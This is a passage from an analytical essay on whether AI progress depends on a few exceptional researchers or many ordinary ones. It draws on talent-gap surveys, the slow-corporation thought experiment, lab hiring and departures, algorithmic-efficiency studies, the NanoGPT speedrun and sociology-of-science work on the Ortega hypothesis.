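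### Estimates of the gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering, it was 3.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times for the overall figure before they saw the answers.

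Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its later, larger model of AI progress, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), treats research taste separately from coding. Taste includes setting research directions and learning from experiments. In the model, taste is lognormally distributed among researchers, with a long tail of unusually good ones, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median.

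| Source | What it compares | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | A company of its best against a company of its median, all skills | 6.25 times | Opinions of eight people |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | The same, research taste only | 3.25 times | Opinions from the same survey |
| AI Futures Project | 99.9th percentile against median, research taste | 3.7 times | Modellers' judgement |
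| Owen | None | No figure | Interviews with eight people |

All the figures in the table are judgements. AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland include a similar warning in their forecast. Measuring the gap would require giving matched teams the same compute and problem, which no laboratory seems to have done. Epoch AI knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality, because existing tests use small, isolated tasks that are very unlike a project with millions of lines of code.

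The survey question is also about upgrading everyone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a few people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that real companies are halfway between the two extremes. On that assumption, a company that replaced all its above-median people with median ones would slow down by a factor of 2.5. At λ = 0.4, it would need about ten times the staff to make up for this, but the swap replaces half the company rather than a few people.

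The lognormal distribution gives a rough answer for a smaller group. Suppose the laboratory of a hundred researchers described earlier loses the five with the best taste. If the laboratory's overall taste is the average of its researchers' taste, as in the AI Futures Project's model, it falls by only about 6%. If instead everyone works on ideas chosen by the researcher with the best taste, the loss is nearly a third, because the best remaining researcher has about 2.0 times the median taste, down from about 2.9 times.

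Researchers differ by the same amount in both cases, so the size of the gap doesn't settle the dispute. It also matters whether a laboratory lets its best judges decide for everyone else, and laboratories surely vary in this. Few would put one person in charge of every experiment, but senior researchers very likely have more influence than their share of the headcount.

Replacements from outside might be much worse. Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. If they are right, a lab that lost its best people would do better to promote from within than to hire from the wider field, at least until the new hires had learned the work.

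### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, published a thought experiment in 2025 that touches on the same question. They wanted to know how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems did all the research. They imagine three companies that use the same total amount of compute but have very different workforces. (An H100 is a specialised AI chip made by Nvidia.)

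| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a frontier company | Like today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

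Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. He argues that if having less time, fewer people and no star researchers slows SlowCorp that much, then having more time, more people and only star researchers should speed up AutomatedCorp by a similar amount. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about twenty times.

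Greenblatt and Lifland allow for the parallelisation penalty by making the second increase in staff much larger than the first. Going from 800 people to 4,000 at an exponent of 0.7 gives roughly a threefold gain, as does going from 4,000 to 200,000 at an exponent of 0.3.

The thought experiment can check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A person who thinks SlowCorp would be hopeless but AutomatedCorp would barely beat NormalCorp needs to explain the difference. The thought experiment offers no evidence about how badly SlowCorp would do, since the tenth is a guess. It also can't isolate the effect of talent, because SlowCorp has less time and fewer staff as well as weaker people. A version that tested the concentration view would keep NormalCorp's year, its 4,000 staff and its chips, and remove only the people above the median.

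Greenblatt and Lifland consider the objection that a company may need a few very good researchers but gain much less from having many of them. SlowCorp has lost its few stars, while AutomatedCorp has gained many more than it needs, so SlowCorp's loss could be larger than AutomatedCorp's gain. Accepting this objection means accepting much of the view that a few top researchers set the pace.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a different objection, that nobody today knows how to use SlowCorp's 625,000 chips per researcher. Current methods suit the current ratio of people to chips, so a company suddenly put in SlowCorp's position would struggle, whereas one that had always worked that way would have developed suitable methods. Similarly, a laboratory that lost its top researchers would probably do worst in the first months and then reorganise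 around the people it still had.

### What high pay shows

In 2025 Meta set up a laboratory to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It tried to hire leading researchers from its competitors, reportedly offering some of them packages worth $100 million. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the figure public and had an obvious interest in how people saw the offers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that superstar researchers earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times what most of their colleagues at frontier laboratories earn, and that postdoctoral researchers earn around $50,000.

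Large differences in pay can come from small differences in ability, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Usain Bolt won the Olympic 100 metres in 2012 by 0.12 seconds, for example, and few people remember who came second. Epoch AI therefore thinks it is very incomplete to explain top researchers' pay by saying they are ten or a hundred times better than others, though that is the simplest explanation. The superstar effect requires that one person's work reach a large market and that quantity be a poor substitute for quality. AI research seems to meet both conditions, since ChatGPT has almost a billion users and a single improvement to the underlying model can reach all of them.

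A race to AGI raises the price of top researchers further. If the first company to build AGI would gain $1 trillion, and hiring a certain researcher raises Meta's chance of being first by one hundredth of a percentage point, that researcher is worth $100 million to Meta. Almost all of that value comes from Meta winning instead of someone else. If another company would otherwise have built AGI a week later, the world gets it only a week sooner. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to make trades slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

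Large computing budgets have a similar effect even without a race. If a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on compute, one person who made that compute 1% more productive would cover a $100 million salary.

Companies may also be paying top researchers for things other than talent. These researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Their knowledge gives an employer an advantage until it spreads, but that advantage has little to do with how hard they would be to replace in making the next discovery.

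Pay provides some support for the claim that many ordinary researchers can't replace the best ones. If Meta made the reported $100 million offers, it preferred one person to the hundred researchers it could have hired at a million dollars each. Meta's managers might be wrong, but they know more about the work than most outsiders and they were spending real money. We can infer very little from the offers about how much better the best researchers are, because a company in a race would pay a great deal for someone only slightly better.

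### Meta after the hiring

Meta's hiring also looks like a test of the concentration view. If that view is right, a company that hires enough of the right people should soon lead. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many users in 2025. Axios reported on their successor in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (April 2026). Meta had brought in Wang to lead its new laboratory. Meta was releasing new models within a year, but it had not taken the lead. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place when Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, updated its general index in September 2026.

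This is evidence against the idea that hiring star researchers is enough, at least within a year or so, but it is weaker evidence against the view that a few top researchers set the pace. The new recruits had to learn to work with each other and with Meta's systems, and Meta may not have let them make the important decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, so its released models may not be the best it can make.

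Meta's spending on computing makes the result still harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' planned capital spending 77% above the previous year's, and much of that money goes on data centres and chips. If Meta's models improve, the cause could be the new people, the new chips, or both. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how well Meta's old team would have done with the new chips, or the new team with the old ones.

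OpenAI lost several well-known researchers to Meta in the summer of 2025 and still released a leading model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. But it kept many other strong researchers and was buying far more compute, so this shows only that OpenAI could stay at the frontier without those particular researchers.

### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI had already had larger losses. Dario Amodei, who led its research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, including Tom Brown, the first author of the paper on the language model GPT-3. They founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic now competes with it to build the most capable model.

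Both sides can use this history. A small group left and built a second frontier laboratory within a few years, as one would expect if ability is concentrated in a few people. But in that case their departure should also have slowed the company they left, and it hardly paused. The founders also took detailed knowledge of how to train large models, and investors gave them billions of dollars to apply it. They may have succeeded because they were exceptional, or because they were among the few who had already done the work once.

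OpenAI lost other senior people in 2024. Sutskever, then chief scientist, left in May, and John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August. In September, chief technology officer Mira Murati and chief research officer Bob McGrew announced their departures. If any company's departures could slow the frontier, these were good candidates.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score, shows no such slowdown. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Frontier progress therefore sped up in the year of the departures and has stayed fairly steady since.

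On the distributed view this is unsurprising, because thousands of people contribute, their good and bad years average out, and the total depends on staff and compute, which kept growing. A proponent of the concentration view can answer that most of the people who left OpenAI kept working. The index follows the best model from any company, so a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still contributes to it. They could also credit the speed-up to the few people who developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024.

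Sutskever comes closest to having really withdrawn. He founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that it would release nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. The public frontier has kept its pace without him, but he is only one person, and his most important ideas were already in wide use. Older fields have more cases of people who stopped altogether, because eminent scientists died or were dismissed.

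A moderate slowdown would also be hard to see in the index. If every frontier laboratory lost the best 5% of its researchers and overall progress slowed by 12%, the larger of the two figures calculated earlier, the index would rise by about 13 points a year instead of 15. Epoch AI's own estimates of the trend already differ by a point. Its *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Even if the scores were precise, a year of faster spending on chips could easily hide a 12% slowdown. The steady trend is therefore good evidence against the claim that the whole field's progress depended on OpenAI's departing leaders, but weak evidence about whether a wider refusal by top researchers would slow it down.

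## The case that many ordinary researchers are enough

Yudkowsky worries about AGI more than almost anyone, but *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes most of the researchers he met at conferences on AGI, then a tiny field, as ordinary. He put them one level above the average attendee of a mainstream AI conference, but below leading figures such as John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. One man who ran a funded AGI project at a large company was a creationist, and Yudkowsky concluded that nobody had to pass any test to start such a project.

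He thought the field had lost its best people. In the early days of AI, brilliant researchers worked on human-level AI because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 most people of that ability understood the difficulty and worked on something else, which left AGI largely to people who didn't understand how hard it was.

For this reason, he didn't panic when another project promised general intelligence within five years. He considered the researchers harmless as individuals, but added that "only the mob of them is dangerous", because its members can learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate tricks that work.

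### The accumulation argument

Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from natural selection, as his argument about hardware did, and it has four steps:

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence just by keeping whatever happened to work.
2. Even an average engineer is far better at finding solutions than natural selection is.
3. A community of engineers can also keep what works, provided that its members share their results.
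4. Such a community may therefore produce an AGI, with about as much control over what it turns out like as natural selection had over us.

He says only that this may happen and gives no date. For the second step, he guesses in the comments that an engineer can do in one year what natural selection does in about a million.

Taken literally, this guess implies implausibly fast progress. Animals have had nervous systems for something like 600 million years, so 600 engineers could repeat the whole process in a year, and far more people than that worked on AI in 2008. The guess looks less absurd with a parallelisation penalty. At λ = 0.4, a thousand engineers would do the work of about sixteen and need nearly 40 years. Neither figure is a forecast, but the large gap between them shows that the argument depends on how well many people's work adds up, which we can't learn from natural selection.

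The third step also tacitly assumes that a community can recognise its successes, which it must do to keep them. Natural selection worked without such judgement because animals that failed left no descendants. AGI researchers in 2008 had no agreed way to tell whether a program had brought them closer to general intelligence, so they could easily have accumulated techniques that didn't help them reach it.

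Language models later gave ordinary researchers a usable measure of progress. These models learn to predict the next word of a text, and researchers can measure their error, called the "loss", on text the models haven't seen. A lower loss has fairly reliably gone with a more capable model, so a competent engineer can check whether a change helps without a theory of why.

Even with a good measure of progress, the route to AGI might include a step that looks like a mistake until someone has finished it. A crowd that keeps only immediate improvements would never take that step, so the step might require an exceptional person who could see its value in advance.

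A reader of *Above-Average AI Scientists* asked why a crowd of mediocre researchers would be more dangerous than a single laboratory, since involving more people seemed safer. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that he worries about people building an AI without understanding it, but that worry applies just as much to a single laboratory that works by trial and error.

### Fifty chemists or one genius

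Yudkowsky's post begins with a man who wanted to help build Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had trouble explaining to the man that he had no hope of doing so. The man replied that if a master's degree in chemistry wasn't enough, Yudkowsky would struggle to find anyone.

The commenter James Miller sided with the chemist, arguing that most of the benefits of innovation have come from gradual improvements to existing products. For that kind of work, he would rather have fifty people who were barely clever enough for the chemistry degree than one person with Yudkowsky's IQ. He suspected that AGI would arrive in the same way, as services like Google search slowly got better at understanding requests until one could pass for a human in conversation.

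Someone replied that a fifty-fold difference in productivity between the weakest and strongest programmers or mathematicians wouldn't be surprising when the job was to develop new techniques. Carl Shulman pointed out that the claim that ordinary programmers are valuable could mean two very different things. It could mean that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants would do better than six geniuses alone, or that 2,000 passable programmers would do better than the four geniuses and their assistants.

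Miller answered that the chemist could help in either case. This is true, but the distributed view also has to show that the programmers could manage without the geniuses. A later commenter ranked the team of four geniuses with assistants first, the six geniuses second and the 2,000 programmers last.

When a reader accused Yudkowsky of deciding after a short chat that people couldn't contribute, he replied that he had said only that they couldn't have solved the problem. A commenter, Ben G, doubted that Yudkowsky could judge even that, since AGI might require kinds of intelligence that he was bad at recognising.

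### How language models arose

The history of large language models partly supports both Miller and his critics. Nearly all of these models use the Transformer, a neural network design that eight authors, most of them at Google, published in 2017. They were trying to improve machine translation, which was already a Google product, so Miller was looking in roughly the right place. But they also built on parts that other groups had published in the previous few years, such as attention, which lets a network give more weight to the words most relevant to the one it is processing.

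The eight ranged from Aidan Gomez, an undergraduate intern, to Noam Shazeer, a Google veteran who had already done important work. They were surely more able than a random sample of programmers, but few people outside the field had heard of any of them.

Miller was wrong about the next stage. OpenAI, which had no search engine to improve, trained Transformers to predict text and made them about 1,500 times larger between 2018 and 2020. A fairly small group bet on this approach before most of the field agreed with it. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and later models took hundreds of people. This looks most like the team the commenter ranked first, a few very good people with plenty of able help.

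None of them had the precise theory that Yudkowsky thought AGI researchers should find before writing any code. They made progress by accumulating things that worked, much as he had feared. But they were not the ordinary researchers he had met in 2008. He had also written that a breakthrough might fill the field with people of Norvig's ability. Something like that happened after 2012, when neural networks began to win competitions and companies started paying very well for people who could train them.

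### Whether scaling lowers the talent needed

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use a lot of computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, while many researchers had hoped to win by programming in a human understanding of the game. Sutton gives similar accounts of Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, researchers built in what they knew about the subject, which helped for a while, but a more general method worked better as computers improved.

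If Sutton is right, a lot of expertise becomes unnecessary. A laboratory can build a language model without great linguists by taking a general method that somebody else invented and getting much of its improvement from buying more chips. Sutton's history supports Yudkowsky's earlier claim that hardware can replace understanding, and suggests that it can replace some talent as well.

But Sutton didn't claim that ordinary researchers would be enough, and his history can also support the concentration view. Somebody had to invent the general methods. Most of the researchers in his examples backed the wrong approach, often for years, and people with better research taste might have steered them away from it sooner.

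Another objection is that running a huge training job is itself a scarce skill. In 2022 Meta published an account of training OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Very few people then had experience with anything similar.

Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, on a cluster of up to 16,384 chips. Staff had to make a significant intervention only three times because software handled the rest. Experts had built much of their scarce skill into tools. This lowers the reproduction threshold, since a less experienced team with the same tools could now repeat the run. The tools will be less useful to the first team that trains on a cluster ten times the size, where new problems will arise that no tool yet handles.

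### What drove the efficiency gains

If AI progress came from thousands of small tricks, thousands of ordinary researchers could plausibly have produced it. An earlier analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) used experiments to find where this gain came from.

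Researchers took a small modern Transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the standard network before the Transformer, but the measured gain from all the improvements together was 7.9-fold.

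Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If this trend continues, the advantage would be 77-fold at 2017 scale and 352-fold at 2023 scale.

They found one other change whose value grows with scale, a correction to how compute is divided between making a model larger and training it on more text. OpenAI researchers published a rule for this division in 2020, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that the rule put too much into size. People call the correction "Chinchilla", after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

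| Change | Estimated gain at 2023's scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns, and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues say that nobody has put much work into scaling LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers. When they raised or lowered their estimate of how fast the gap grows by 25%, the two largest changes still supplied more than half of the total.

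Their 3,360 also falls short of the earlier estimate of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Better data or a long tail of small improvements might explain the difference. But even if small improvements explain all of it, the two largest changes would still account for just over 70% of the gain. (All of this stops at 2023, before reasoning models.)

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason the big gains depend on scale: laboratories were scaling up, so they developed algorithms that suited large computers. If compute had stayed scarce, researchers might have found more tricks for small models, and the gains might have been spread more evenly.

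### Few ideas or few people

A field can depend on very few ideas even if many people could have them. The table counts ideas, so it does not show that a few exceptional people set the pace.

Suppose a field needs one big idea. In one version, five people could find it, and each has a 20% chance per year. In the other, a thousand people could, and each has a 0.1% chance per year. In both versions, finding the idea takes about a year on average, and one person gets the credit. But if one of the people who could find it refuses to work on the problem, the average wait grows by three months in the first version and by about nine hours in the second.

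To choose between these versions, we would need to know how many other people were close to the same idea. Scientists in other fields have often made the same discovery independently. Chinchilla looks like something many teams could have done. The earlier rule was wrong partly because OpenAI's researchers worked it out from models that were too small, and DeepMind corrected it by training more than 400 models and measuring carefully. That took good researchers and a lot of compute, but it doesn't seem to have taken a genius. The Transformer is harder to judge because it was a new design rather than a better measurement.

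We can estimate how much time the Transformer saved. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, a field with only LSTMs would take a little over four years to make up a 352-fold disadvantage by using more compute. This estimate could be too low, because the gap widens as compute grows and because investors might have bought fewer chips if the results had been worse. It could also be too high, because someone might have found the Transformer or something like it in the meantime.

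The results are also a problem for the accumulation argument. Gundlach and colleagues warn that innovations that depend on scale may look modest in small experiments, and that some might even do harm there. The Transformer's inventors were lucky that eight chips were enough to show it worked. But the Chinchilla correction made little difference at the sizes OpenAI had originally tested, so researchers with small computers, however many there were, would have had no reason to adopt it. Only people with enough compute to test ideas like this can recognise that they work, whether or not those people are exceptional.

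### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is probably the best available record of what a scattered group of people can do by sharing small improvements. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants race to train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a standard collection of web text falls to 3.28. They may change almost anything except the data, and each record-setter must publish the code so the next contestant can start from it.

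| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better settings and a newer way to represent word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new method of adjusting the network's weights |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | A newly released software library for attention |
| January 2025 | Just under 3 minutes | Several small changes by six people |
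| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | About sixteen small changes |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | Further small changes |

The record has fallen further since. BestHub's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports that people had cut it to 79.7 seconds before an AI system from the company Recursive beat them. Wang (2026) gives the new time as 77.34 seconds, which would make training 35 times faster than at the start.

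METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, from 36 contributors, by how original the ideas were. Shallow changes, such as installing a newer version of some software, and moderate ones that took some expertise together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas sped it up by only a further 1.5 times or so. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 89% of the gain therefore came from work that many competent engineers could do. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the reverse for large models, where two major innovations supplied 88%.

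Some of the contestants were outsiders. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the person behind most of the improvements in the autumn of 2025 says they don't work in AI, have no friends who do, and had been studying language models in their spare time for six months. One of their changes saved about four seconds by updating some of the model's weights only every other step. Another saved three seconds by making sure the model read documents from the beginning instead of from somewhere in the middle. They recommend testing many ideas quickly, and expecting most to be bad, instead of trying to guess which ones are good.

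However, even this contest had a star. Jordan, who runs it, contributed to all nine records between June and early November 2024, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8. He also helped invent Muon, and OpenAI later hired him. After early November his name disappears from the list of record-setters, and over the next eleven weeks other people cut the time from 7.8 minutes to 2.9. Progress was slower than in the previous month, but the easiest improvements had already been made. This is only one case in a very small field, but it is about as close as we can get to watching a group lose its most productive member, and the group kept making progress without much trouble.

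Muon is an example of how sharing helps good researchers as well as ordinary ones. Neither Jordan nor the researcher Jeremy Bernstein seems to have had the whole idea at the start. Jordan had worked out parts of it in an earlier contest to train image-recognition networks quickly. Bernstein then sent him a draft paper that suggested a faster way to do the main calculation. Jordan says the method would have been too slow to be useful with the standard technique.

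AI agents provide an unusual but useful test of how much progress sharing can produce without originality. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 attempts at a related contest to use as few training steps as possible. They beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60, mainly by combining and tuning methods that people had published. When Prime Intellect allowed them to use only new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline. This suggests that contributors without new ideas can still improve a record, as long as others keep supplying ideas.

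One reader of the contestant's account was also worried about sharing. This reader had avoided publishing similar thoughts about AI for years, and wrote that if everybody did the same, there would be little progress except when it was a good idea. The contestant replied that laboratories were probably far ahead, and compared the worry to asking whether a school chemistry class will lead to nuclear weapons. If small tricks matter only in bulk, both were partly right, because tricks would stop accumulating if everybody withheld them, but one person doing so changes almost nothing.

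### Whether small gains carry over

The contest's results would matter much less for AGI if they worked only on tiny models. Jordan accepts that some of the methods probably won't scale, but a good part of the gain carried over when he used the contest's code in October 2024 to train a model about twelve times larger. That model matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a test of common sense and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, at a time when the small model trained about three and a half times faster than at the start of the contest.

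Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, also finds that the contest's improvements help the larger model almost as much as the smaller one. He estimates that compute efficiency at this scale has grown about 1.6-fold each year since 2019. Unlike the Transformer, none of the contest's methods clearly becomes much more valuable as models grow, and some are probably hacks that work at only one size.

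Frontier models are hundreds of times larger again. Muon did work on much larger models, and METR notes that the developers of two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, used it. But the company behind Kimi K2 had to modify Muon to keep training stable at that size, which took skilled people and a lot of chips. Prime Intellect later wrote in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that they have no strong conviction that methods from this kind of contest would be useful in real training.

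Ordinary contributors can probably give frontier laboratories a steady supply of small efficiency gains and an occasional larger one. We have much less reason to think they could produce the next Transformer. The contest rewards whatever cuts a few seconds from a small model's training time, so an idea that helps only in models a thousand times larger would never appear in its records.

### The median researcher problem

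John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, raised a different difficulty in a 2024 post called "The Median Researcher Problem". He agrees that ordinary researchers greatly influence their field, but thinks this is bad for it. He argues that ideas spread if they appeal to roughly the median researcher, because most of the people who repeat and build on ideas are close to the median. If most people in a field understand statistics badly, for example, work with bad statistics will spread, even though the best researchers can see its flaws. Wentworth concludes that a small group of unusually competent people can do better than an entire field, because they choose better among their own ideas.

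Poor judgement is a serious problem for the accumulation argument, which assumes that the crowd keeps its successes. A crowd with poor judgement would keep many of its failures too, and adding more people like them wouldn't help.

One reply is that judgement matters less when there is a clear test. Jordan's contest rules require contestants to show, with less than a 1% chance of error, that their model reaches the target loss. A bad idea can't stay popular there for long, because it doesn't produce a record. Large parts of machine learning have comparable tests, unlike psychology. Such tests still miss some errors. METR reports that one setting in the contest's code had no effect for months, and none of the human contestants noticed until an AI agent found the bug.

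A frontier lab can also protect itself from Wentworth's problem by letting its best judges choose the experiments. But this gives more power to a few people, which proponents of the concentration view think happens anyway.

The median researcher problem has been severe in AI. In the early 2000s most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, while a small group around Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on them with little support. In 2012 AlexNet won the main annual image recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.

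The clear test eventually worked, because the median researcher could read a table of error rates. But someone had to keep working on neural networks until they produced a result to put in the table. If Hinton and the others had given up in 2005, other researchers would probably have returned to the idea once graphics chips became cheap enough to train large networks. It is much harder to say whether that would have taken one extra year or ten.

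## What earlier sciences show about elites and ordinary scientists

Sociologists and economists were debating the role of elites in science long before AI researchers were. The Ortega hypothesis is that ordinary scientists contribute substantially to progress, because great discoveries build on many modest ones. The Newton hypothesis is that a few outstanding scientists do most of the work that matters and build mainly on each other's work. Its name comes from Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

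The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset probably didn't believe the hypothesis named after him. He thought that geniuses create the framework of a science and that ordinary people can then do useful and rather mechanical work inside it, though he also wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre". His view is closer to four geniuses with 200 assistants than to 2,000 programmers working alone.

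Even if the Newton hypothesis is true, the concentration view could be false, because other people might have been about to make the same discoveries. To test the concentration view, we need to know not only who did the work but also what happens when the best scientists are missing.

### Whom scientists cite

*The Ortega Hypothesis* (Jonathan and Stephen Cole, 1972) tested the idea by checking whose work 84 university physicists in the United States each cited in their most-cited paper. According to the research blog Nintil, about 60% of the references were to people at nine leading departments, which employed 21% of physicists, and 70% were to people with at least one honorific award, who made up 26%. On average, a physicist at one of the nine departments received between five and six times as many of these references as a physicist elsewhere. Less important papers also relied disproportionately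 on eminent scientists.

The Coles tentatively concluded that physics could train far fewer people without slowing down. Some commentators were more confident, such as Dixon (1972), who wrote in *The Spectator* (*Shoddy research*) that the Coles had demolished the belief that humble scientists prepare the way for geniuses.

But 40% of the references were to physicists outside the nine departments, and 30% were to physicists without awards. The best papers may have needed that work, but the Coles argued that the less distinguished scientists had many "functional equivalents", people who could have done the same job. Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks, would be much harder to replace than someone he cited once. This is plausible, but it is an assumption, because citation counts can't show who else could have done the work.

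References also leave out much of what a scientist relies on. Physicists seldom cite the people who improved their detectors and laboratory techniques, or the technicians who kept the equipment running. Two critics of citation studies, M. H. and B. R. MacRoberts, estimated that a paper's references contain only about 15% of the influences on it, according to *A Contribution to the Dispute on the Ortega Hypothesis* (Kretschmer and Müller, 1990). Their own paper, *Testing the Ortega hypothesis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 1987), called the results of such studies artifacts and recommended suspending any policy that relied on them.

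Nintil thinks that counting uncited influences would make citations even more unequal. For example, biologists constantly use PCR, a method of copying DNA, without citing its inventors, who are already very well cited. Uncited use may favor the already well cited when the method is famous, but this seems less likely for a technician's improvement to a vacuum pump, and nobody has counted both kinds of influence.

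Eminent scientists may also cite each other partly because they move in the same circles. Kretschmer and Müller looked at four journals in philosophy, psychiatry, physics and social psychology. In three of them, authors tended to cite people who had published about as much as they had.

A much larger study, *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010), still favours the Newton hypothesis. It examined nearly 870,000 papers from 2003 and almost ten million of their references. In every broad field, the most-cited 1% of papers cited other top papers more often than ordinary papers did. To check that scientists weren't just citing work that was already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which hadn't had time to become famous, and got similar results. The pattern was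 strong in medicine and biology and much weaker in the physical sciences, which included computer science. They also note that top papers cite a good deal of middling work, and nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it.

Stephen Cole later gave up the claim that physics could safely shrink. With G. S. Meyer, he studied physicists who became assistant professors in the United States between 1963 and 1975, a period when hiring rose and then fell. Of those hired in the first three years, 45% received no citations over the next 11 years in the two leading American physics journals that Cole and Meyer tracked. But according to Nintil, the proportion who went on to do cited work stayed about the same whether departments hired many people or few, so twice as many recruits produced about twice as many good physicists. This counts against the view that a field already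 employs nearly everybody capable of advancing it. It is still compatible with most recruits contributing little, since departments evidently couldn't tell in advance who would do good work.

### When eminent scientists die

Sudden deaths provide better evidence about whether star scientists are replaceable. Their timing is unrelated to how the field is going, so researchers can compare what happens afterward with what happens around similar scientists who lived.

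In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They matched these coauthors, an average of 47 per star at American medical schools, with similar coauthors of living stars. After a star died, the coauthors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. If the 47 were equally productive, the loss per death equals the work of two to four of them, in addition to the work the star would have done.

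A star might help coauthors through ideas or connections. Azoulay and colleagues found larger losses among coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's. They found no extra loss among coauthors of stars who were well connected to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Coauthors therefore seem to have mostly lost a source of ideas. Recent and close collaborators suffered only slightly more than others, so the difficulty of replacing a team member doesn't explain much of the loss.

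The study followed only people who had worked with the star, so it is weaker evidence for the concentration view than it looks. According to MIT News, the study's researchers already suspected in 2008 that when one circle of scientists shrank, another might grow to replace it.

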